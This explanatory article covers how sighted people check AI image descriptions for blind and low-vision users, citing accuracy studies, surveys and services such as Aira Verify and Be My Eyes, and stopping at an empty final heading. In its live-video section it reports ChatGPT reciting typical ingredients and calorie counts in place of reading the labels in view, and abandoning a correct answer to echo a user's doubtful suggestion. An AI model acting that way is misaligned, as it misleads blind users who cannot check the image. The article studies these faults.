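# Human verification of AI image descriptions for blind and low-vision users

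## AI image descriptions and the people who cannot check them

An AI image description is text or speech that a model produces about a photo, a screen or a live camera view. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people, meaning those who cannot see well enough to compare a description with its image, use these descriptions to read their post, tell one can from another and learn what is in a relative's holiday photo. Some descriptions are wrong. A sighted user who hears that a green jacket is blue can look at the jacket, but a blind user usually has to accept the answer or find somebody who can see. In human verification, a sighted person compares the AI's description with the image and tells the user whether it is accurate.

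### How a photo becomes a description

Suppose a blind man wants to know what is in a box from his kitchen cupboard and how long to heat it. He opens a description app, holds his phone over the box and takes a photo, without knowing whether the label is in the frame. The app sends the photo to a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The model converts the image into lists of numbers. It uses these, along with any question the man has asked, to generate an answer one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. The phone then reads the answer aloud.

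Nothing in that procedure compares the finished sentence with the box. The likely continuation is usually correct, because the image strongly influences the choice. But if glare covers the heating time, the model may still generate "four minutes", since so many boxes carry a similar phrase. This is a hallucination, which is content that the image does not support but the description presents as if it were there. The other common fault is an omission, where an otherwise correct description leaves out a detail the user needs, such as the line about peanuts under the ingredients. The user may notice a hallucination if it contradicts something he already knows, but nothing in the text would make him suspect an omission.

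In practice, people ask more than once. Robinson's (2026) account of a University of Maryland study of 11 blind users describes a man who photographed a pan and asked an app whether the sausages were brown yet. The app answered that some spots were still slightly pink, and he kept photographing and asking, about four times in all, until the food was done. He had wanted a cook's advice, such as to stir a little and give it five more minutes.

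People can also get AI descriptions without taking a photo. Images on web pages and in documents can have alt text, a written description that is read aloud by a screen reader, the software that speaks the contents of a screen. Many images have no alt text, but a model can generate a description instead. Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* describes how TalkBack, the Android screen reader, does this with the company's Gemini model. Since 2025 users have also been able to ask TalkBack questions about the image.

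### From volunteers to live camera assistants

At first people did all of this work. In 2010 a research app called VizWiz let blind users photograph something, speak a question and get answers from crowd workers, people who do short online tasks for small payments. Be My Eyes followed in 2015 with unpaid sighted volunteers who take a video call and say what the caller's camera shows. According to Robinson, it has connected hundreds of thousands of blind and low-vision people with volunteers. Aira, an American company, offers a paid version of this help through visual interpreters, trained sighted people whose job is to describe what a user's camera or photo shows. All three services gave users a human answer from the start, so there was no AI description to check.

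Automatic captions arrived alongside these services, and for years they were very short. In 2016, Facebook began generating alt text that listed objects the photo might contain. Google still illustrates Lookout, its object-recognition app, with a picture of two bar stools and the caption "two stools". A caption like that gives only a number and a kind of furniture, which leaves little room for hallucination but omits nearly everything else in the picture.

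In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 made it possible to get paragraphs of fluent description and ask questions about them. Be My Eyes used it to build Be My AI, which answers questions about a photo immediately, with no wait for a volunteer. The Maryland researchers analysed 418 interactions with this app. Participants typically asked questions of 10 to 20 words, and the app's responses were more than ten times as long. Be My AI opened every conversation with a full description of the photo, even when the user wanted only one detail. One woman who was looking for her keys had to listen to a description of the whole room. The researchers criticised the wasted time. Long descriptions also affect accuracy, though the researchers did not measure this. A description of a kitchen counter that runs to a hundred or so words contains perhaps a dozen separate claims, any of which may be false, and a sighted person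 has to check each one to confirm the whole description.

By 2026, users no longer had to take a photo to get a description. MacRumors (2025) reported in May that Google was rolling out a live camera view in its Gemini apps for iPhone and Android, which let users stream their surroundings to the model and talk about them. But the Czech technology site SMARTmania points out that a blind user still does not know, before asking anything, whether the label is in the shot, whether it is too close, or whether the camera is filming the ceiling.

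Google launched Guided Vision in Gemini Live, Gemini's spoken-conversation mode, on 1 October 2026. The feature describes what the camera shows, answers follow-up questions, and tells the user how to move the phone, with directions such as pan right, tilt down or step back. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, lists reading tiny labels, finding a dropped earbud, matching the colours of clothes and describing an unfamiliar room among its uses. Google had previewed the feature a month earlier in a demonstration that MarkSarch (2026) passed on to a forum for blind users in *Google introduce new accessibility feature call Guided Vision!*. In it, somebody points a phone at a spice rack and Gemini directs them to the oregano. A mistake there would be easy to catch, since the user can open the jar and smell it. Apple had introduced a comparable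 feature, Live Recognition, about a year before Google, according to Digital Trends' *Guided Vision brings Gemini real-time visual assistance for accessibility*.

According to SMARTmania, Aira helped with visual descriptions of tens of thousands of hours of training data, and more than a thousand BLV members of its tester network tried the model in everyday situations and reported problems. The launch came without accuracy figures, as ETV Bharat's *गाइडेड व्हिजन* (2026) noted, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether this work made the descriptions accurate. Spoken help with framing should reduce errors that occur when part of a label is out of frame, but it does not help when the model misreads a fully visible label. Google warns that descriptions can be wrong and tells users not to rely on the feature for navigation or obstacle detection, or to use it in place of a white cane.

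### What users say about errors

The American Foundation for the Blind, a non-profit, surveyed 1,735 American adults between 1 July and 15 October 2025. According to *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), all of them already used AI at least occasionally, and 1,070 reported a disability or health condition. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, August 2026) gives a more detailed analysis of the 622 respondents who used AI for visual description. Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision, 168 were sighted and had other disabilities, and 164 had no disability.

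| | BLV users (290) | Sighted users (332) |
|---|---|---|
| Use descriptions at least once a day | 51% | 9% |
| Use them to read text | 93% | 60% |
| Use them to describe photos | 78% | 42% |
| Use them to describe scenes | 78% | 44% |
| Say an AI mistake hurt them | 21% | 9% |

In the last row, 61 BLV users said an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 14 of the sighted disabled users and 15 of the nondisabled users. BLV people made up a little under half of the description users but about two thirds of those who reported harm.

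Hanuschock and Silverman suggest two reasons for the gap. BLV users may be unable to confirm a description by looking, and some use descriptions for financial or medical papers, where a mistake can do more harm. The table shows a third reason, which is that daily users encounter many more descriptions than occasional users and so have many more chances to encounter a bad one. The survey cannot separate these three reasons. The 21% is a share of people, counted over however long each had been using these tools, and not an error rate. Measuring how often the descriptions are wrong requires comparing them with the images, which a survey cannot do.

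The figure could be too low or too high. It relies on self-reports, so it misses errors that users never noticed or blamed on something else, as when someone follows a wrong heating time and blames the microwave for a lukewarm dinner. But some of the reported harms seem to be near misses, including the two cases the analysis describes most fully. The survey also asked broadly about applications that turn pictures into text, so some of the trouble may come from plain text-reading software rather than a VLM. The respondents are not a cross-section of blind Americans either. In the whole survey sample, nearly three quarters had at least a bachelor's degree and only about one in ten was over 65, although sight loss is most common in old age. The survey did not include people who had never taken up AI.

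Most of the 622 description users rated the descriptions favorably. Of these users, 8% called them extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate, 29% somewhat accurate and 1% not at all accurate, while 4% were unsure. Disabled users gave higher ratings than nondisabled users, with more choosing "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%) and fewer choosing "somewhat accurate" (27% against 36%). Disabled users, who use these tools most, may have learned which questions the tools handle well. Alternatively, many of them may not have seen the mistakes that made others hesitate, since most of the disabled group were BLV. A general fondness for AI probably does not explain the difference, because fewer disabled than nondisabled users rated AI speech captions "mostly accurate" (50% against 59%). The survey results are not enough to tell whether practice or unseen errors explain the higher ratings, but if unseen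 errors play any part, satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy in the group that depends on the descriptions most.

Two of the cases show how people discover AI errors. One respondent used an AI tool to read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. The tool gave "some very incorrect information", and the respondent wrote that this would have led to serious filing mistakes if a human had not checked it. Another respondent asked an AI for the directions on a tube of medication for the skin, and it answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The respondent called this an obvious error and resolved to stop using AI for such tasks and to always confirm with a human.

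In the first case, someone who could see the form caught the mistake. In the second, the answer was absurd, and the user could tell it was wrong by feeling the tube. If the AI had said to apply the cream four times a day when the label said twice, nothing about the answer would have seemed wrong. Ordinary errors are like this, such as a wrong digit, a value from a neighbouring line of the table, or last year's date. Silverman and colleagues recall that a panel of 32 experts, consulted earlier by the AFB, had warned that AI image descriptions could contain mistakes that are not obvious to users.

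The central difficulty is that the people harmed by a wrong description are the least able to see that it is wrong. Most quality control in consumer software relies on users to notice and report errors, and that step is weak here. Users can catch some errors with their other senses, common sense or a second photo, but a sighted person has to check for the rest.

### Checking a description and replacing it

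"Confirm with a human" can mean two different things. In the tax form example, a sighted friend can compare the AI's reading with the form line by line, saying that this amount is right and that one belongs in the box below. She is then a checker, a sighted person who compares an AI description with its image. Or she can ignore the AI's reading and read the form aloud, replacing the AI's description with her own. When a service does this, by passing the user to a person who answers without using the AI's description, the step is a handover.

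A handover to a person and a check of the AI's answer may both give the user the right figures, but they do not give the same assurance. After a handover, nobody has established whether the AI was wrong, and parts of its answer can remain unchecked. If an app tells a user that a ready meal heats in four minutes and contains no nuts, and she asks a volunteer only about the heating time, nobody has checked the claim about nuts. Checking covers only what the checker compares with the image. The checker can also be tempted to accept a fluent description that is wrong, whereas a person who answers afresh starts from the image alone.

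Live assistants make it harder to compare the description with the view, because the view keeps moving and the description is spoken, so someone has to be watching at the time. Google and Aira tried this before Guided Vision became a product. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page offers testers a research prototype for blind users "with live, professional, human oversight", and Aira says its visual interpreters supervise for safety in the same programme. The Braille Monitor (2025), the magazine of the National Federation of the Blind, called it a pilot project with a waiting list.

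The accounts of the October 2026 launch mention no interpreter on the line with Guided Vision; the user talks to the model. Lynette Frison, who is blind and led the community of testers, told SMARTmania's readers that she sees the feature as an addition to human interpreters, not a substitute for them, and as useful for quick tasks that don't require talking to a person. On that view, the user has to decide which tasks are quick ones without seeing what the model has got wrong.

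## How often the descriptions are wrong before anyone checks

An AI's base error rate is the share of its descriptions that are wrong before anyone checks them. Users would want to know it when deciding which tasks to leave to the AI, and services that employ checkers need it to estimate how many wrong descriptions those checkers will see. The rate varies with the task and the quality of the photo, and for some tasks no figures exist. In the most careful test so far, one model misdescribed 1.5% of clear photos of household products and 25.1% of blurred, badly framed or rotated ones.

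### Kinds of error, and which ones sound right

A description can name the wrong thing, name the right thing but the wrong variety, get text wrong, add a detail that isn't in the image, or leave out what the user needed.

Users often can't tell when a description names the wrong object. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, gave four models a blurred photo of a can of light red kidney beans. One model got it right. The others described sliced strawberries in syrup, tomato soup and turkey chili. All of these come in cans, so somebody holding the can would have no reason to doubt any of them. The size of a mistake has little to do with whether the user notices it. The advice to chew tablets from a tube of skin medication was plainly absurd, but the strawberry description would stay believable until someone opened the can.

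Captions that get only the variety of an item wrong are even more believable, because they are mostly true. A caption might label Diet Coke as Coke Zero, or fried chicken as grilled. The packages feel the same, and the user already expects something similar.

Misread text varies in how much harm it can do. One model read the word "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk but named a different brand, Horizon Organic, an error a blind user could not have caught by touch. A caption that describes a 12-ounce can of soda as a 12-pack is harmless, because the user is holding one can.

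Invented details tend to be things that usually go with the subject. In *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested*, a small trial by the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, the AI described a plant as being in a garden, though the picture showed no garden.

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. None of the four models Garg and colleagues tested correctly reported that a pack of ground beef was 90% lean, although the figure was visible in a corner of the photo. The same team surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users, who reported missing information more often than any other error, even though they could report only the omissions they had discovered.

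Judging by what sounds right gives blind users little protection against wrong descriptions. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 20 blind and low-vision (BLV) people and 20 sighted people to rate answers to questions that blind people had asked about their photos. The answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4V, an early version of Google's Gemini, and experienced human describers. Sighted raters who could see the photos gave Gemini significantly lower marks for correctness than the other two. BLV raters, who judged how likely each answer was to be correct, gave all three sources high marks, averaging 0.84 out of 1.

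In interviews, the blind and low-vision raters said they found an answer more convincing when it gave a lot of detail and less convincing when it expressed doubt. GPT-4V and the human describers often mentioned that a photo was blurred. Gemini, the least accurate of the three sources, seldom did, and the raters trusted its short answers partly for that reason.

### The test on blind people's product photos

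Garg and colleagues took their photos from VizWiz, the 2010 research app. Users had asked more than 70,000 questions through the app, and *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) turned material from it into the first public image dataset to come from blind people. In later versions of the dataset, five crowd workers captioned each photo and five marked flaws such as blur.

From 23,431 photos, the researchers kept those that contained text and that at least three of the five workers could recognise. A photo counted as clean if at least four workers saw no flaw and no more than one reported any particular flaw. It counted as flawed if at least four workers reported the same type of flaw. The researchers then checked both groups by hand and kept only photos of a single packaged product. They excluded clothes, books, banknotes and printed papers because they could not verify the contents objectively.

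To have a correct answer to compare the captions with, the researchers wrote down the product, brand and variety shown in each remaining photo. When they were unsure, they searched online for pictures of the packaging. A second researcher confirmed every entry, and they dropped any photo whose contents they could not determine. They kept all 729 clean photos but only 1,130 of the 1,696 flawed ones.

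The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two that anyone can download and run, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B. Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI, another popular description app, both ran on GPT-4-class models, so the GPT-4.1 results come closest to what users of those apps were hearing. Every model received the same instruction to name the object, product type, brand and variety and to avoid vague language.

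Four researchers marked the 7,436 captions without knowing which model had written them or which flaws the photos had. They accepted spelling slips and synonyms such as "soft drink" for "soda". They marked a caption wrong if it misstated or omitted the brand, sub-brand or a key ingredient, or if it contained a serious hallucination. To test whether they applied these rules alike, all four first marked the same 200 captions. Their agreement was 0.859 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is high for such judgements, and it makes the results below more trustworthy than scores from software that only compares wording.

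| Photos (number) | GPT-4.1 correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash correct | Llama 3.2 90B correct | Molmo 72B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (729) | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Flawed, all (1,130) | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only (143) | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only (250) | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only (55) | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
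| Several flaws (670) | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation (132) | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1 described 11 clean photos and 284 flawed ones incorrectly. On flawed photos, the two downloadable models were wrong more often than right, a drawback for users who want to keep their photos on their own machines.

A person's base error rate therefore depends on how good their photos are. With GPT-4.1's results, someone would get a wrong description about 4% of the time if one in ten of their photos were flawed, and about 13% of the time if half were. Before Garg and colleagues narrowed their two groups to products, flawed photos outnumbered clean ones by about two to one, and at that ratio the rate would be near 17%. These estimates are rough because the test left out photos of middling quality.

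The 25.1% error rate is probably too low for flawed photos in general, because the test excluded the hardest ones. If GPT-4.1 had failed on all 566 flawed photos that the researchers dropped while labelling, its error rate would have been 50%. Some of those photos showed only a barcode, and the right response is to tell the user that the product isn't visible. Strict marking, however, raised the error rate. "Lemon Head candy" counted as wrong for a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends, though it would satisfy a user who only wanted to know whether the box held sweets or cereal. The instruction to avoid vague language may also have led the models to guess a specific product when "a can of beans, brand unclear" would have been safer. The models also had to answer from a single photo, whereas a user can take another.

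The test also gives no error rate for small print such as expiry dates and ingredient lists, which Garg and colleagues left out of the scoring because they could not label them reliably. A model that correctly names a box of crackers may still misread its expiry date.

### What blur, framing and rotation do

Blur reduced accuracy the most overall, followed by bad framing and then rotation. Blur tends to make small lettering unreadable but not large logos, so a model can still identify the brand even when it can't read the flavour or strength. This helps explain why so many wrong captions are partly correct.

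When a photo is badly framed, the model has to infer what is missing. GPT-4.1 and Gemini both recognised a bag of Tide Pods from fragments of the two words. But when a photo of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero cut off the brand name, GPT-4.1 described it as Dr Pepper Zero and the other three models described it as Pepsi. Inference works when the visible part of a package matches only one product, and the user can't tell whether it does.

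Rotation was the least harmful flaw for three of the models but the most harmful for Molmo, which got only about a third of the photos right when rotation was their only flaw. An accuracy figure for rotated labels would therefore mean little without the model's name.

Of the 1,130 flawed photos, 670 had more than one flaw. A second flaw did further harm, though less than the first, apparently because the models already failed on some photos with only one. Small differences between photos could still determine whether a model was right. All four models failed on a blurred, sideways photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in which half of the first letter was out of frame. Three of the four got it right in a second photo, which was also blurred and sideways but had shifted slightly to show the whole letter.

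Rounded labels, as on cans and bottles, did not significantly affect whether captions identified the product correctly. Large panels of text, such as a nutrition table or the back of a box, made a correct caption less likely, mostly for Molmo. These results cover only naming the product, since nobody scored the harder task of reading the whole panel aloud correctly.

GPT-4.1 was almost 24 percentage points less accurate on flawed photos than on clean ones. On flawed photos, it was about three points more accurate than Gemini. Helping users take better pictures could therefore improve accuracy more than switching them between these two models, which is a good argument for spoken camera directions like those in Guided Vision. The directions would need to address blur as well as aim.

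### Longer answers, live video and textbook pictures

Many questions can't be marked against a short answer. Huh and colleagues gave six models 600 questions, also from VizWiz, split evenly between identifying things, describing them, reading text and everything else. They used GPT-4 to score how well each answer matched the short answers that crowd workers had given years before. GPT-4V scored 0.68, which doesn't mean that 32% of its answers were wrong, because human experts scored only 0.60 on the same measure. The experts had sometimes answered a question that the crowd had given up on, or declined one that the crowd had answered.

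In Huh and colleagues' study, GPT-4V's answers averaged 73 words, compared with 41 for the human describers' answers. Even when the photo was good enough to answer from, 45% of GPT-4V's answers included information from outside the image, such as a food's origin or a popular recipe for it, compared with 12% of the human answers. A checker can't confirm such information by looking at the photo, and the researchers did not try to verify every statement.

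Outside information becomes a more serious problem when the model gives it in place of something the user asked it to read. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) accompanied eight blind and low-vision people as they used ChatGPT's live video mode, which was released in December 2024. Their tasks included sorting spray bottles and finding an umbrella. ChatGPT could do well when the camera had a clear, still view. It correctly identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa, and it guided a man to tilt another bar away from the light so that it could read the label.

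One woman held up two seasoning bottles with no nutritional information facing the camera and asked about the ingredients. ChatGPT listed what such seasonings usually contain. When she asked for the ingredients on the bottles themselves, it gave her much the same list. Another participant asked how many calories were in some cartons of juice, and ChatGPT said 150 to 170 per serving was typical. The cartons in that task had either 35 or 100. ChatGPT added that calories vary by brand and told her to check the label, but she could not see it.

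Follow-up questions could turn a correct description into a wrong one. A participant was holding two bottles of spray, both ruby grapefruit, and ChatGPT named the scent correctly. When she asked if it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer to peppermint citrus, then gave those same words when she asked what the label said. Asking again is one of the few checks a blind person can make alone, but even getting the same answer twice doesn't prove much. In the DAISY Consortium's trial, repeated requests to the same service mostly brought back the same content in slightly different words.

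Live video also allows omissions that cannot occur with a photo. ChatGPT told one man it would speak up when it could see the main label on a bottle, but it said nothing as he turned the bottle all the way round. Another participant asked eighteen times whether an umbrella was in view before ChatGPT found it. Chang and colleagues recorded these failures in detail but did not calculate an error rate, and their study of eight people was too small to give a reliable one.

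For video, the closest thing to an error rate comes from *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Of its 761 videos, 530 came from visually impaired people who post online, and trained annotators filmed the rest to imitate them. On questions about the surroundings or objects in view, GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.8 and GPT-4o 56.6. Scores were lower when the model had to guide somebody step by step, for instance towards an object. GPT-5 scored 51.7 on this task, and the other two each scored 43.5. None of the three scored above 22 at giving unprompted warnings of hazards such as obstacles and stairs, a task in which correct warnings given at the wrong moment also lose marks.

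Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade the answers to questions and the step-by-step guidance, including its own, so the exact scores may be somewhat unreliable. They still suggest that answers to questions about a blind person's moving camera view are wrong far more often than captions of a clean product photo.

*ADCanvas* (2026) found a much lower error rate in a tool that helps blind video makers write audio description, the narration that tells viewers what is on screen. Of the tool's 68 answers to their questions about the footage, 4 (5.9%) contained false information. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. The count also excluded omissions, which would have raised it. The two video studies used different footage, questions and graders, and their error rates range from about 6% to 40%, so no single figure represents video as a whole.

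The DAISY Consortium tested versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude on images from an open science textbook, where bad photography is not a problem, and all three made mistakes. Many concerned the background, such as describing a wall as wooden boxes, but some were false statements about the main subject. The consortium reported no error counts and did not intend the trial as a full evaluation.

One of its examples shows how length affects error. The textbook's own alt text for a photo of a toad describes the animal as light-coloured with bright green spots. Given an example of a short description to follow, Gemini wrote "A green toad sits on a concrete surface", which leaves out the spots. Two looser requests for the same photo produced long paragraphs that mentioned the markings, but one placed the light source on the left and the other on the right, so at least one was wrong. This error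 is unlikely to harm anyone, but a sighted editor checking the paragraphs would still have to look for it.

### What newer models may change

Where the studies name a model version, it dates from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released several successors. No known study has tested a 2026 model on blind people's own photos. Even recent papers can test older models. *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, published in March 2026, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

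Tests on other images give mixed evidence on whether newer models do better. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which used general images, found that GPT-5 hallucinated in 26.0% of cases and the later GPT-5.2 in 27.7%. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were 32.8% and 32.2%. But in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), whose title refers to models' weak points and not to blind users, GPT-5.5 scored well above GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro well above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

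Some of that progress probably carries over to photos of blurred cans and sideways boxes. Garg and colleagues chose photos that people could identify, so a better model has room to improve on GPT-4.1's 74.9%. How much today's models have improved on that figure is unknown, so applying the 25.1% error rate to an app in October 2026 would be a guess. Better image recognition also won't prevent every error. If the heating time is outside the frame, no model can read it, and accuracy then depends on whether the model declines to answer or supplies a likely number.

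## How services bring in a human checker

Blind users of description apps can bring in a sighted person in two main ways. Aira lets them send the AI's answer to an interpreter, who compares it with the photo. Be My Eyes lets them call a volunteer, who looks at the object and gives a new description. People also work with description models without the user having to ask. Editors correct AI-written alt text before publishing it, and Aira's interpreters sometimes consult an AI during a call. In a trial with Google DeepMind, Aira's interpreters listened to a live AI and could take over when it went wrong.

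### Aira Verify

Aira announced Access AI, its photo-description feature, in March 2024, after consulting more than 30 of its users. The design included interpreter checks from the start. Aira (2024) released a test version on 2 April to people on a waiting list, giving priority to longer-standing users. On 4 July it opened the feature to everyone, with or without a paid subscription, and named the check Aira Verify.

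A user takes a photo or picks one from the phone's gallery, and Access AI returns a description. The user can ask follow-up questions or add more photos. To have an answer checked, the user presses the Aira Verify button. According to Aira's *In Case You Missed It*, the app then sends an interpreter the images, the user's messages and the AI's responses, and the interpreter determines whether the responses are accurate. In AppleVis' *Access AI from AIRA Explorer* (2024), a thread on a forum for blind users of Apple products, a tester reported receiving either an "OK" or a revised description in about half a minute.

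The messages let the interpreter see what the user wanted to know. The same tester had generated a copy of the Hollywood sign with her name, Charlotte, in place of the original word. An AI description made the picture sound perfect, but a sighted friend told her the name was misspelt. When she tried again, the AI repeated its mistake until she pointed it out, then apologised and read the sign as "CHARLOTEE". Its agreement did not confirm the misspelling, since a model may accept whatever the user suggests. An interpreter who could read that she was worried about the spelling would know to check every letter, whereas one who saw only the picture might well approve a description that got the name wrong.

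Interpreters also have to decide which mistakes matter. In the National Federation of the Blind podcast episode *Google and Aira announce an AI visual interpretation pilot*, presenter Jonathan Mosen recalled asking an AI whether his power bank was charged. It answered that it was full, but a sighted person in the room said the display read 82%. Troy Otillio, Aira's chief executive, said this was clearly a hallucination. He added that calling a black power bank blue would also be a hallucination, but not a material one.

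An "OK" from an interpreter could therefore mean that every statement is true, or only that nothing important is false. Aira does not define "OK" in its announcements. Otillio said the company knew its hallucination rates because professionals validated sessions. He said the rates varied with the image but gave no figures.

A chat may also contain several photos and a dozen answers, and Aira does not explain whether the interpreter's "OK" covers all of them or only the latest. Any answer the AI gives afterwards is unchecked until the user presses the button again. Access AI has three description lengths, and the shortest gives the interpreter less to check.

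The most serious weakness is that the interpreter works from the same photo as the model. People can often make out more than the model can, but Garg and colleagues had to drop a third of their flawed photos because they couldn't establish what was in them. With a photo like that, an interpreter can only report that the answer isn't visible, and the user then has to take another photo or start a call. Verify is free, but calls started from Access AI use up the user's minutes unless a special offer covers them.

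Aira has since changed what it may do with images sent for checking. Later in 2024 it started Build AI, which gives users free minutes in exchange for call recordings that help train AI. At first, Aira excluded Access AI images and messages from the programme. It then extended Build AI to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Under the terms in *Your Build AI Questions—Answered*, Aira may share with its AI partner the images that members send for verification, and the recording may include somebody reading the messages aloud. Aira says it withholds sessions that contain financial, medical or identifying details.

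Aira still offered the check in 2026. It mentioned Aira Verify in its App Store listing in January, and the April listing still said users could "choose to verify with a human". In June, AviationPros' *AUS Adds Aira Service to Improve Accessibility for Blind and Low-Vision Travelers*, a report on Austin's airport, also mentioned that a live interpreter could verify the AI's results. Nothing since then indicates that Aira has withdrawn the option.

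### Calling a volunteer instead

In the AppleVis thread, one commenter asked whether the volunteer button in Be My Eyes would do the same job as Verify. Both involve a sighted person, but the Be My Eyes volunteer starts with the user's question, while the Verify interpreter starts with the AI's answer.

A user who doubts what Be My AI told them can video call a volunteer. Be My Eyes' *How AI and Humans Are Transforming Accessibility* (2025) says that many users will try the AI first and move on to a volunteer if the answer needs more nuance. It doesn't mention volunteers being shown the AI's text, so a volunteer may learn what the AI said only if the user repeats it.

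This has a clear advantage over Verify when a photo is blurred or badly framed, because the volunteer can ask the user to turn the tin, move it closer or switch on a light instead of relying on the photo the model got wrong.

A video call works less well when the thing in the photo is no longer there. Someone who photographs a notice at a bus stop and wonders about the times after getting home can show it to a volunteer only by holding the photo up to another camera. Aira users can reopen an old chat and send it for verification.

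If the volunteer and the AI disagree, the user has to choose between them. Most people would probably believe the volunteer, and they would usually be right to. But a volunteer watching a shaky video may misread small print that the AI read correctly from a sharp photo. Someone who could see both the photo and the AI's text would be better able to tell which is right. Unless the user reports the disagreement, the company may never learn that its AI made a mistake.

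Be My Eyes claims that the AI has increased demand for its volunteers, but it gives no call numbers. Its chief executive, Mike Buckley, said only that calls to volunteers had gone up while AI sessions had "gone through the roof". The AI may have attracted new users who then discovered the volunteers, or the whole service may have grown for other reasons. Some people may also have called because the AI's answers weren't good enough. Counting those calls would give some indication of how often the AI fails, but Be My Eyes did not separate these groups.

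More calls would not necessarily mean more checking either. Buckley attributes the growth partly to a "thirst" for human connection, and the company's example is someone asking whether a shirt matches their trousers. An AI can describe the colours, but the user wants a person's opinion. A volunteer who says the outfit looks great gives that opinion without establishing whether the AI described the colours correctly.

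### Hybrid taggers

Be My Eyes lets users choose between a person and a machine. Cloudsight patented a system in which software makes that choice. The company also makes TapTapSee, an app that identifies objects for blind users. The patented system predates fluent AI descriptions, and its answers are short labels, or tags, such as "white car".

*Image processing methods* (Folkens and Mazur, 2017) describes a system in which an image-recognition program proposes tags and measures its confidence in them. If the confidence is above a set threshold, the system returns the tags. Otherwise, it sends the image to a human reviewer, who supplies tags. In another version, the program and the reviewer start at the same time, and the system can cancel the reviewer's job if the program is confident enough. The system can also refine a vague answer. For example, it might send a picture of a white car to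 somebody who knows about cars, who could identify it as a white Ford Granada.

This approach is closer to an automatic handover than to Aira Verify, because the reviewer writes tags instead of marking the program's tags right or wrong. Users don't have to guess which answers are doubtful, but no person sees the image if the program gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

The patent was intended for more than blind users. Folkens and Mazur also suggest using the tags to select advertisements, and one version of the system calls in a reviewer depending on the tags' estimated monetary value. Such a rule could leave a photo of a medicine label unreviewed even if it matters a great deal to the user.

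A patent describes a design but doesn't prove that TapTapSee worked this way. Cloudsight does advertise a "Hybrid" service that combines machines and humans, alongside one that uses only AI. Garg and colleagues list TapTapSee as an automated tool, and Aira and Be My Eyes as human-powered ones. If people did tag some of the app's photos, users could easily have mistaken those answers for the machine's and not known to give them extra trust.

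### Correcting alt text before publication

An editor can review AI-written alt text before any blind reader comes across the image. This review matters more as AI drafts become common. The DAISY Consortium notes that both specialist and mainstream publishers increasingly use AI image descriptions.

Typically, software drafts a sentence or two for each picture in a textbook, on a web page or in a set of lecture slides. An editor or someone in a university's disability office then sees the draft beside the picture and approves, rewrites or deletes it.

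The editor can also read the surrounding text to see why the picture is there. The American Foundation for the Blind complains that AI drafts tend to be generic because they are based on predictions of what people want. Its example is a caption about people smiling at a party, attached to a stock photo of three people in suits at a funeral. An editor with the article open would notice the mistake at once.

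Leaving out a detail can be as bad as including a false one. Gemini's short description of the toad, written without the surrounding text, left out the spots, so it would fail readers of a chapter on the animal's markings. A reviewer therefore has to add what the lesson needs as well as remove what is false.

The editor may not know the subject well enough to check the description. Someone who doesn't know chemistry can confirm that a diagram contains a hexagon and several letters but miss that the description names the wrong compound. A hurried editor can also approve a whole batch of drafts without reading them. Readers can't tell from the text whether a description was properly checked, because alt text has no standard place to record who wrote or checked it. Everyone who reads the page benefits from the editor's corrections but also gets any errors the editor missed, and they can't ask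 the editor questions as they could ask an interpreter on a call.

### When the interpreter asks the AI

In May 2026, Aira described reversing the roles in Verify by having human interpreters consult AI. Everette Bacon, its chief of blindness initiatives, said in Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026) that interpreters can "quickly pivot to AI" for a faster answer when they get a difficult question on an unfamiliar subject.

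The user calls an interpreter as usual and shows them, say, a boiler with a code flashing on its display. The interpreter can read the code but doesn't know what it means, so they ask an AI and pass on the answer. Aira's interpreters could already use search engines and maps during calls, so the AI is one more source for them to consult.

The interpreter is well placed to check anything visible. If the AI refers to code E4 and the display reads E9, they can see the mistake. They are much less able to check what the code means, because they turned to the AI when they didn't know the answer themselves. They could confirm the meaning in the boiler's manual, but that would use some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

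The caller may also trust the answer too much. They hear it from a trained person who can see the boiler, and may assume that the person knows about boilers. Bacon did not say whether interpreters tell callers when an answer comes from an AI. A brief disclosure would let callers decide whether to look for a second source.

Interpreters still have to answer some questions by looking for themselves. Otillio told Semafor that counting the stairs left in a staircase was still too difficult for AI.

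### The trial with Google DeepMind

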